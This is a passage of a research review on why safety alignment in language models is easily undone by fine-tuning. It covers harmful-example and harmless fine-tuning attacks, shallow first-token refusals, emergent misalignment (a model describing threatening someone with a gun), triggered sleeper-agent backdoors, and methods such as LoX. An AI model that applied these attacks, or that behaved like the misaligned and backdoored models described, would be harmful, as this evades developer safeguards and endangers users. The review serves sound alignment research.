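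In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the result to eight open models from five organisations. With 100 harmful examples and less than an hour of GPU time, they undid safety training that they estimated had used about 100,000 examples. The models remained useful for ordinary tasks and complied with kinds of harmful request absent from the fine-tuning data. The examples were all single exchanges in English, but the change carried over to longer conversations and to French and Chinese. A hundred English examples can't teach a model to answer harmful questions in Chinese, so the models must already have had that ability.

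### An early plateau

A small number of fine-tuning examples can do most of the damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), fine-tuning a DPO-aligned Llama 3.1 model on 100 harmless examples raised its attack success rate from 0% to 66.96%, and using 5,000 examples raised it only to 67.88%.

The plateau suggests that a small early change affects how the model handles most harmful requests at once, leaving little for more training of the same kind to change. If fine-tuning weakened alignment gradually, with every 100 examples turning 67% of the remaining refusals into compliance, the ASR would pass 99% within 500 examples. The paper found similar early collapses in models aligned by SFT, and concludes that the fragility does not come from any particular alignment algorithm.

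However, the ASR may have stopped rising because the models were getting worse overall. The researchers gave the same harmless fine-tuning to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without the added alignment. Its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25%. A model that weak may fail to write a usable harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse, which would hold the ASR down. In one of the SFT-aligned models, the ASR fell from 85.7% to 74.8% between 100 and 5,000 examples.

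The plateau also depends on the fine-tuning method. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's alignment broke down almost immediately under full fine-tuning but gradually under LoRA. With LoRA, its attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 harmless examples and 44.8% after 5,000, while its MMLU score stayed at 65.3%.

The number of examples is also not a stable measure across papers. In 2023, one pass through a whole instruction dataset raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR to 16.1%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repeated training on just 100 examples from the same dataset raised the newer Llama model's ASR to 75.4%. The experiments used different models and training procedures, which the number of examples doesn't reflect.

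### The first few tokens

Experiments by Qi and colleagues in 2024 suggest why alignment is so fragile. They found that most of the difference between aligned and base models lies in the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and an aligned version of Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". Much of these models' safety therefore depends on whether the answer opens with a refusal.

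Ordinary alignment training does little to teach a model anything deeper. People who write example responses don't normally begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the pattern to next-token training and argues that it affects SFT, RLHF and DPO alike. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive updates from many parts of the loss, while a late token contributes mainly to its own part. The right training can overcome this tendency. For example, the reasoning-based method in *SAVeR$^2$* changed the model's predictions throughout the response.

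The same concentration makes alignment easy to undo. In SFT, the gradient pushes up the score of the desired token with a strength of

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose an aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, but would give each later token 0.9 once the answer had begun. Fine-tuning on that answer pushes with a strength of 0.999 at the first token and 0.1 at each of the others. The attack presses hardest where the alignment is. Qi and colleagues measured this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat: the loss and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the harmful examples, and those were the positions where the model's predictions then changed most.

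This calculation does not include pretraining compute or alignment compute. If a model with a compute ratio of 0.001 and a model with a ratio of 1 both give the harmful opening a probability of 0.001 and the later tokens 0.9, fine-tuning pushes their scores equally. A higher ratio would help only if the extra training changed those probabilities, which it might not.

A little fine-tuning can also strengthen alignment. The 256 safety recovery examples, which taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to break off a harmful answer, barely changed the compute ratio. Yet the success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for an attack that searches for a disruptive string of text to add to the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for one that varies how the model samples its answers. The improvement came from the kind of example used, and the model lost little of its general usefulness.

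Shallow alignment in the first few tokens doesn't fully explain the damage from fine-tuning, though. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the loss that protects the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2% and the summaries were almost as good, which supports the idea that the damage comes through those tokens. But the Gemma model's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% under the ordinary loss, even though its refusals were just as uniform and its alignment was also concentrated at the start. Fine-tuning on harmful examples made both models unsafe, so shallow refusals seem to leave a model vulnerable to deliberate attack but not necessarily to harmless fine-tuning.

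### Emergent misalignment

Refusing harmful requests is only one part of alignment. In 2025, researchers found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, sometimes expressed a wish to hurt people or take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects, even though the fine-tuning data contained no such statements. They called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and evaluated more than a million responses. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 neutral sentence openings. For example, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described threatening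 the person with a gun. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure-code version did significantly worse than its secure-code version.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs, and three others did so in one. Larger models tended to become more severely misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

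The misalignment usually appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93.3% of the skill by step 8 of 40, a fifth of the way through training, and was still no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. Its alignment then fell sharply. Across the seven runs in which open models became misaligned, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment retained 93% of the skill on average. Five of the seven retained at least 90%, and the other two retained 75% and 87%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives no access to intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

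In these models, general behavior took more fine-tuning to change than refusals did. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on about 1,000 examples of insecure code before its behavior on unrelated subjects changed measurably, whereas ten harmful examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The comparison is loose because insecure code is only indirectly related to the sentence openings, and because the open models were trained with LoRA, which also slowed the loss of refusals in the Llama experiments.

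Content closer to the tested behaviour did much more damage. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. No stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance. Early stopping can separate a skill from its side effects only when the two are distinct, and here they overlap. Many of the test's sentence openings concern harm and human safety, so a model that has learned to give dangerous advice has already learned part of what the test measures.

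Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more. DeepSeek-V3.1's insecure-code version scored 3.06 and 4.42 points below its secure-code version in the two runs, while the gaps for the corresponding base model were 1.34 and 2.29. Post-training does not seem to have protected the model here, but it may not have made it more fragile either, since a model that starts near the top of the scale has more room to drop.

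### Whether alignment is erased or masked

A model can look aligned after early stopping and still be misaligned. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version, although the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure-code counterpart. Similarly, a model that has stopped refusing might still have hidden alignment.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's signal to refuse in place but lets a signal to comply override it. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in models whose safety had been broken by 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after 5,000 harmless examples. The researchers also decoded each layer's internal state as if it were the final layer's, to see which words scored highest. After harmless fine-tuning, the score for refusal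 words still rose from layer to layer, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and went higher.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Starting a broken model's answer with a refusal phrase cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, which the researchers take as a sign that the safety training had survived. But the 2024 experiments on Llama 2 showed that this also works on base models, which have had no safety training. The researchers also copied the final layer's internal state from the intact model into the broken one, at the point where the answer begins, and recovered 96.9% of the preference for refusing. Since the model computes its next-token scores directly from that state, almost any difference between two models would transfer this way. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative.

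The quick recovery after ten examples needs a comparison too, because a model that had never been aligned might also learn to refuse quickly. In relearning experiments, Huang and colleagues used unsafe training to bring a model's safety rate back to within half a percentage point of its starting value. The model then relearned safe behaviour faster than it had first learned it, especially after a long alignment stage. Because the models behaved alike when the second round of safety training began, the difference must come from something the unsafe training had left in place. The researchers call this the rehearsal priming effect.

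The same model wrote the responses used in both rounds of safety training, so part of what the trained models retained could be that model's phrasing, rather than values or even a general disposition to refuse. Retraining them on safe responses in an unfamiliar style would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

A little fine-tuning can also undo the repair of a misaligned model. Huang and colleagues gave models emergent misalignment, repaired them with good advice, and then brought the misalignment back with a few steps of bad training. A developer therefore can't assume that a repaired model has lost the effects of its earlier training just because it behaves normally. But an attacker only needs an aligned model to comply, so it makes little difference to them whether its alignment is erased or masked.

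### Planted behaviour that survives

Behaviour added by a little fine-tuning can't always be removed by a little more. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models to misbehave only in response to a trigger, and the misbehaviour survived later safety training. A replication on two Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that whether the behaviour survives depends on the model, the optimiser used to plant it, and whether the training included written reasoning. Including the reasoning seemed to make the behaviour easier to remove, the opposite of what the original paper reported.

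The trigger helps explain how a small change can last. Safety training that never includes the trigger does not directly train the model to change its behaviour when the trigger appears, and tests that omit the trigger can miss that behaviour. In the 2023 experiments, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a planted trigger complied with 63.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 4.2% when it was absent.

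Refusals lack this protection because almost any instruction-following data trains a model to do as it is told, and that habit can carry over to harmful requests even if the data contains none. A tiny amount of fine-tuning compared with pretraining can produce both refusals and triggered behaviour. How long they last seems to depend more on whether later training affects them than on how much compute was used to train them.

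### What the experiments do not compare

Most of these attacks target models from before the large increases in reinforcement learning, whose compute ratios were presumably low. The attacks show that a little fine-tuning can undo alignment in such models, but not that the low ratio is the reason, because none of the experiments varies it. In the equation depth = a + b × log(compute ratio), they measure depth over a narrow range of ratios, which provides almost no information about b. Comparing the models doesn't help much either. Ten harmful examples did more damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo than to Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the two differ in size, data, training method and fine-tuning procedure, and possibly in compute ratio.

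The other missing comparison is with fine-tuned behaviour unrelated to safety. If a writing style or a new skill disappears just as quickly, alignment isn't unusually shallow. *When Safety Routing Breaks*, one of the few papers to check this, trained models on science questions or news articles, then on 100 harmless examples of the kind that had broken the refusals.

| Model and test | Original score | After task training | After 100 harmless examples |
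|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, science | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5, science | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1, news | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5, news | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

The paper concludes that safety is much more fragile, since these scores fell by 1.5 to 13.5 points while the ASR rose by about 60 points or more. But the models had most of each score before the task training, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much of the gain from that training survived. Llama gained nothing from its science training. In two of the other three cases, the model lost more than it had gained, and only Qwen's gain from news training largely survived. Safety training on a Llama model raised its refusal rate on a separate test, StrongREJECT, from 44.8% to 90.5%, and training on 100 harmless examples brought it back to 47.0%, a loss of 95% of the gain. Two of the task gains were only about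 two points, too small for a firm conclusion, but the results give little reason to think safety is a special case.

Newer experiments run similar tests on other planted behaviours. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) trains models to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions, suppresses this behaviour by several methods, then checks whether harmless training on up to 6,000 reasoning examples brings it back. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found, in a single run, that a behaviour survived harmless training better when midtraining came before the alignment stage.

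Huang and colleagues come closest to comparing alignment with an unrelated behavior under the same procedure. They trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and repeated the experiment in the reverse order. In both cases the models soon returned to their original balance of sentiment, no matter how long the first stage lasted, just as the safety-trained models had returned to their original safety rate.

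## Experiments that vary the amount of alignment training or pretraining

Three groups have varied the amount of alignment training while keeping the base model fixed, which bears directly on the compute ratio, and their results differ. Huang and colleagues found that longer alignment training left traces in models but did not noticeably slow their return to unsafe behaviour. Of the other two groups, one found that more alignment training made safety harder to remove, and the other found that it made safety easier to remove.

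### More preference training, less damage

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, aligned four copies of the Llama-2-7B base model using DPO on 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 or 65,600 human preference judgments, with three passes through the data. They then fine-tuned all four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate was 0% or 1% for every model before the mathematics training. Afterwards, it was 33% for the model with the least alignment training and 15% for the model with the most.

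The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives three different figures for the least aligned model: 33%, 47% and 53%. The 53% comes from an appendix, which lists 53%, 32%, 36% and 15% in order of increasing alignment data. The 47% comes from another table, which gives 11% for the largest dataset. With only 100 requests, sampling error could explain the small rise from 32% to 36%, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 33% and 53%. In all three versions, the most aligned model did much better than the least aligned one.

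Other fine-tuning data gave less consistent results. The identity-shifting attack in this table trains a model on ten examples to be absolutely obedient, and its figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | Later fine-tuning | ASR with 22,500 alignment examples | ASR with 65,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 47% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary instructions | 69% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | Identity shifting | 69.3% | 84.3% |
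| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 12% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary instructions | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | Identity shifting | 48.3% | 36.6% |

More alignment data helped in four of the six comparisons. The last row is weak evidence because its 36.6% is the average of three runs that varied widely, at 68%, 0% and 42%.

Perin and colleagues also examined the weights. They found the ten directions in each weight matrix that carried most of the change from alignment, then measured how large a part of the model's total change from the base model lay in those directions. With 22,500 alignment examples, the mathematics training cut this proportion from 0.43 to 0.17. With 65,600 examples it fell only from 0.39 to 0.22. The researchers read this as fine-tuning wearing away the safety directions, but the proportion would also fall if fine-tuning left those directions alone and added changes elsewhere.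 If the two sets of changes are perpendicular, fine-tuning multiplies the proportion by

1/√(1 + r²)

where r is the size of the fine-tuning change divided by the size of the alignment change. The measured drops correspond to an r of about 2.3 for the smallest alignment dataset and 1.5 for the largest. On this reading, more alignment training helped because it moved the weights further, so the same mathematics training disturbed them less in proportion.

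All of these models had tiny ratios of post-training to pretraining compute. Llama-2-7B was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, so even if every response had filled the 1,024-token limit, the ratio would have been about 0.0001 with the smallest alignment dataset and 0.0003 with the largest.

### More positive examples, a faster fall

Ji and colleagues found the opposite effect, which they call rebound. They used SFT to train Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favourable or unfavourable continuations of film reviews in one version, and safe or unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, in the other. Models with more positive training started out better, but they fell faster after a small amount of negative training and ended up worse than models with less positive training. The decline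 then levelled off.

The pattern persisted when the researchers used DPO for the negative stage of the film review experiment. It also appeared when they reversed the order and trained models on unfavourable reviews first, so the effect does not depend on the first behaviour being desirable.

Bach and colleagues summarise the explanation as a restoring force that pulls a model back towards its pretrained state and grows stronger as deeper alignment takes the model further away. That could explain the faster fall, but not the lower final score. If the speed of the fall depended only on a model's current score, a model that started at 90% would at some point pass through 70% and from there follow the same path as a model that started at 70%. It could catch up with the other model but never drop below it. The curves do cross, so the models must differ in something besides their scores. One possibility,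 suggested by Huang and colleagues' theory, is that training on more positive examples leaves a model's responses more narrowly concentrated, but Ji and colleagues did not measure this.

The elasticity theorem doesn't predict the crossing either. By its formulas, the amount of alignment data barely affects how much each negative example damages the alignment fit, so increasing the positive examples from 1,000 to 10,000 should make no visible difference. Relative to the pretraining fit, alignment should deteriorate more slowly, because k is ten times smaller. The theorem doesn't predict a faster fall on either measure, so the rebound experiments don't confirm it.

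Ji and colleagues separately tested resistance, their term for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. They saved three successive checkpoints during SFT and had each one answer new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The size of the gap varied. For Llama-2-7B, for example, it was clear on ordinary instructions (0.159 backward, 0.202 forward) but negligible on a truthfulness dataset (0.1719 backward, 0.1721 forward).

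This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the two directions use different texts. One checkpoint's answers may be more predictable than another's, which would lower the loss for any model trained on them. Comparing KL divergences instead of losses would remove this effect. The earliest checkpoint had also already gone through a third of SFT, so training backward to it did not return the model to its pretrained state.

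### Why the results disagree

A third experiment helps narrow down the causes. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained the Llama-2-7B base model by SFT on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with different numbers of safety examples, which were Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful prompts. The table below shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model classified as unsafe after further fine-tuning. The safety examples were chosen at random, except in the last column, which used all of them.

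| Later fine-tuning | No safety examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 21.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 100 requests for lists | 79.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| Ordinary instructions | 55.3% | 56.3% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Dialogue summaries | 55.7% | 48.7% | 36.7% | 29.7% |

The 7B model trained with 7,774 safety examples was safer after every kind of fine-tuning than the one trained with 1,000, and the same was true of Llama-2-13B. However, the unsafe share rose more in the models with more safety data. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, it rose by 61 percentage points in the 7B model with 7,774 safety examples and by 55 points in the one with 1,000.

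These results weaken several explanations for the clash between the other two experiments:

- **Harmless or opposing data.** Perin and colleagues varied the alignment amount mainly against harmless fine-tuning, while Ji and colleagues trained directly against the earlier behaviour. But Hsiung and colleagues' harmful examples also opposed the safety training, and more safety training still helped.
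- **Preference training or SFT.** Hsiung and colleagues used SFT, as Ji and colleagues did, but their results point the same way as the DPO experiment. DPO doesn't guarantee robustness in any case, since the DPO-aligned model in *When Safety Routing Breaks* lost its safety after 100 harmless examples. Its DPO learning rate was a fifth of the one in the *LoX* experiment, so its alignment may have moved the weights less.
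- **Scale.** The range of 1,000 to 7,774 safety examples falls inside Ji and colleagues' range of 1,000 to 10,000.

The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement. An attack success rate can't show differences between models that refuse nearly everything. Suppose one model refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time and another 99.99%. Both would score about 0% on a test of 100 requests, so the test wouldn't reveal the second model's extra alignment. If fine-tuning then reduces the log-odds of refusal by 7 in each, the first model complies 52% of the time and the second only 10%. Ji and colleagues instead averaged a safety score over all responses. That score can differ between two safe models, and can then show the safer one falling further. The same process could therefore look like resilience on one measure and a faster decline on the other, although the choice of measure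 wouldn't make the initially safer model end up less safe.

The similarity between the safety data and the later fine-tuning data may matter more than the amount of safety data. Hsiung and colleagues also selected safety examples by how closely a model's internal representations of them resembled those of the fine-tuning data. At equal size, the least similar examples usually gave more durable safety, by up to 10.3 points. On three of the four tasks, Llama-2-13B even ended about three points safer with 1,000 of the least similar examples than with 5,000 of the most similar. These differences are small, but they suggest that good selection can make up for having a fifth as much data. Ji and colleagues took their positive and negative examples from the same datasets, so the two sets were probably very similar. Nobody seems to have tested whether extra alignment data stops helping and starts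 to hurt as similarity increases.

Hsiung and colleagues' experiment also separates the effect of alignment training from that of total post-training compute. Increasing the safety examples from 1,000 to 7,774 raised their share of the examples from about 2% to 13%, but raised the total number of examples by only 13%. The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute therefore hardly changed, while the models became considerably harder to make unsafe. In *LoX*, all of the post-training was alignment training, so the two effects can't be separated.

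### Longer pretraining and larger models

A developer can also lower the compute ratio by pretraining for longer. Ji and colleagues repeated their rebound experiments on checkpoints of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Under negative training, the scores of models with more pretraining fell faster at first and then more slowly. Earlier checkpoints, from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens, showed the same trend on film reviews.

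This is consistent with the version of the elasticity theorem that compares the two fits, since going from 2.0 to 3.0 trillion tokens makes k 1.5 times larger. It conflicts with the formula for the absolute effect of each negative example, under which that effect is inversely proportional to the amount of pretraining data and so should shrink by a third.

Larger models also rebounded more. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their positive training faster at first. The compute ratio would not capture this effect, because the parameter count cancels out when dense models of different sizes use the same numbers of tokens for pretraining and SFT.

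Longer pretraining may instead make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model, on the same kind of preference dataset that Perin and colleagues used. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% lower on a science question test. On such tests, the 3-trillion-token version did about as well as a version with half as much pretraining.

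Checkpoints from a single training run also differ in their learning rates, because developers lower the rate as pretraining goes on. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate sometimes prevented the damage, but it could also leave the model worse at the new task.

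They explain this with a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. When the network learns feature n, with strength σₙ, its loss under noise changes by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. Learning the feature reduces the loss by σₙ², but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, which adds 2dγ²σₙ. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. A feature of strength 1 then lowers the loss by 0.9, while a feature of strength 0.05 raises it by 0.0025. Pretraining eventually reaches features so weak that learning them does more harm than good once someone perturbs the model.

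This sensitivity could also explain the TinyLlama result. If later checkpoints are more sensitive, the same negative examples will change their behaviour more, whether or not the models tend to revert toward pretraining. The overtrained models also lost abilities learned in pretraining, whereas elasticity concerns the loss of what was learned afterwards. The TinyLlama experiments did not separate these explanations, and comparing released checkpoints may have introduced the same learning-rate problem.

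Springer, Goyal and colleagues did not test safety, and they found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. By then, the model had been trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,300 to 3,000 for the OLMo-1B checkpoints, so the decline may depend on the amount of pretraining relative to model size.

### Buying robustness with compute

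In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a lot of extra compute can make a change to a model much harder to reverse. They studied unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model. In one experiment, they pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. For comparison, they pretrained an "oracle" model on the English alone.

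They first trained two students to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities. One started as the bilingual model and the other with random parameters. Both learned to match the oracle almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean text, the student that had started as the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, because its weights still held what that model had learned. The other student learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

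Lee and colleagues turned this into a method for trading compute against robustness. They suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, damage the weights, and train the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. A higher α made Korean harder to restore but required more training to recover English, and robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. The researchers also removed multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. Small amounts of damage did little to improve robustness there, and clear gains began at an α of about 0.55.

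A test on a larger model was less decisive. The researchers applied a mild version of the method to Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks, retraining on 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved similar trade-offs.

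If the retraining counts as post-training, a higher compute ratio did bring greater depth in these experiments, measured by how hard the training was to undo. But the compute had this effect because it rebuilt a network that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Training the intact bilingual model to match the oracle left its Korean easy to recover.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to values. A model that has truly lost Korean must relearn thousands of words and rules, whereas a model that refuses harmful requests can usually still answer them. Training a new model on its outputs could remove leftover tendencies from pretraining, but the new model would still learn to follow instructions, and training on a few harmful examples might extend that habit to requests it should refuse. The method looks more promising for safety when it also removes the dangerous knowledge. Lee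 and colleagues did not test whether it makes honesty or refusal more durable.

### Changing the method instead of the amount

Perin and colleagues found a way to make alignment more robust with no additional training. Their method, Low-Rank Extrapolation or LoX, compares a model's weights before and after alignment and finds the few directions that account for most of its safety. It then pushes the weights further in those directions:

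new weights = aligned weights + α × (alignment change within the top k directions)

For the Llama model with 65,600 alignment examples, the LoX experiment used k = 6 and α = 1.25, which makes the alignment change in those six directions 2.25 times as large. LoX lowered the attack success rate from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on one set of ordinary instructions, and from 84.3% to 42.3% under the identity-shifting attack. The calculation uses far too little compute to affect the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute.

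LoX lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale before any further fine-tuning, and the model's refusals could be as short as "No" or "None". At an α of 1.5, the model's answers stopped making sense. LoX gave no advantage when the researchers fine-tuned on mathematics at twice their usual learning rate. With only 22,500 alignment examples, it made Llama more vulnerable to identity shifting, raising the attack success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. LoX generally worked better on models with more alignment data, so the amount of alignment still mattered.

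To see why LoX worked, the researchers mapped the attack success rate as they moved the weights in two directions. The original model sat in a narrow safe region, where a small step could make it unsafe, and LoX moved it to a wide, flat safe region. The map covers only two of billions of directions, but it is consistent with the geometric theory, in which safety is more durable when the sensitive directions are flatter.

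The training method also affects which requests a model refuses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that include reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. This table gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a test that includes disguised and role-play requests, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

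| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Models trained with ORPO were the most resistant to harmful prompts, but in two of the three models, SFT with reasoning led to fewer wrong refusals. ORPO's advantage may come partly from having more safety examples, since it used 11,179 prompts drawn from the safety data, while both kinds of SFT used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones.

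The researchers then copied internal states between harmful and harmless prompts to find which parts of each network affected refusal. In the Llama model trained by SFT, the largest effect came from a single attention head, which moves information between tokens. This head worked against refusal. After SFT with reasoning, the largest effect came from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After ORPO, the effects were spread over several such blocks. In all three models, the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts was more similar between SFT and ORPO than between either of them and SFT with reasoning.

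Training on reasoning probably took more compute than ORPO, since it used more prompts and longer answers, but it left the models easier to attack with harmful prompts in nearly every test. Nguyen and colleagues did not fine-tune the models afterwards, so their results concern how well the models resist prompts and how far alignment reaches within the network, not how hard it is to remove. Their internal measurements also varied between runs. When they ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

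### How little of the range the experiments cover

These experiments used small models and, in most cases, narrow ranges.

| What varied | Model size | Largest amount relative to smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Preference examples (Perin and colleagues) | 7B | 2.9 times |
| Safety examples (Hsiung and colleagues) | 7B and 13B | 7.8 times |
| Positive examples (Ji and colleagues) | 2B and 7B | 10 times |
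| TinyLlama pretraining, later checkpoints | 1.1B | 1.5 times |
| OLMo pretraining, checkpoints compared above | 1B | 1.3 times |
| Pretraining in the controlled noise experiments | 15M to 90M | 32 times |

Ji and colleagues also observed elasticity in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it isn't confined to small models. However, that run used film reviews, so it doesn't show how well a large model's safety training lasts.

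The gap in compute ratios is even wider. The most heavily aligned *LoX* model had a ratio of at most about 0.0003, while DeepSeek reported more than 0.1 for V3.2, over 300 times as much. Between those ratios, alignment depth could change steeply or not at all, and the pattern could differ by training method. DeepSeek also probably used most of its extra compute for reasoning and agent tasks, so even a reliable curve for alignment data would not predict the effect of more such training.

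## Alignment in reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning

Reasoning models and coding agents have the highest ratios of post-training to pretraining compute, and most of their added training rewards correct answers and working code. This training could deepen alignment if reinforcement learning entrenches a model's existing behaviour, or erode it if task rewards favour unintended behaviour. There is some evidence for both effects.

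### The training that builds capabilities

The AI researcher Thomas Larsen hypothesizes that a model's alignment depends mostly on whichever parts of training gave it its capabilities, which would be a reason to expect shallow alignment in reasoning models. If a developer takes a very capable model with arbitrary goals and fine-tunes it to say that it is friendly and would never endanger anyone, the model will learn to say this, but probably only as a habit suited to that kind of question. At the other extreme, a developer could train a model from the start on tasks like those it will later perform, with a reward that always scored its conduct correctly. Larsen expects that model to behave in the ways that were rewarded, at least up to about human ability.

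Larsen compares current alignment training to a high school ethics class, which rarely changes how students live because almost everything else they study has nothing to do with ethics. A child whose parents, school and church all teach the same religion is much more likely to keep it. Religion takes up a larger fraction of that child's education, and it is also part of how the child learns to do everything else. Larsen thinks the second difference matters more. The habits that guide a model through a long task will probably come from the training that taught it to complete long tasks.

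The compute ratio doesn't measure what fraction of reinforcement learning goes to alignment or how closely that training is connected to capabilities. At the same ratio, one developer could use 20% of reinforcement learning for separate lessons in honesty, while another could use 2% to train honesty within the hardest engineering tasks. If Larsen is right, the 2% could produce deeper alignment. A higher ratio would mean that more of a model's capabilities come from reinforcement learning, which would give its rewards more influence over the model's values, for better or worse.

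Critics of the hypothesis point out that most task rewards carry no information about values. Programming exercises never involve human control, so even a flawless set of tests can't distinguish a model that respects it from one that is indifferent to it. Under the formula given earlier for the ideal result of reinforcement learning, two responses that earn the same reward keep the relative probability they had before training.

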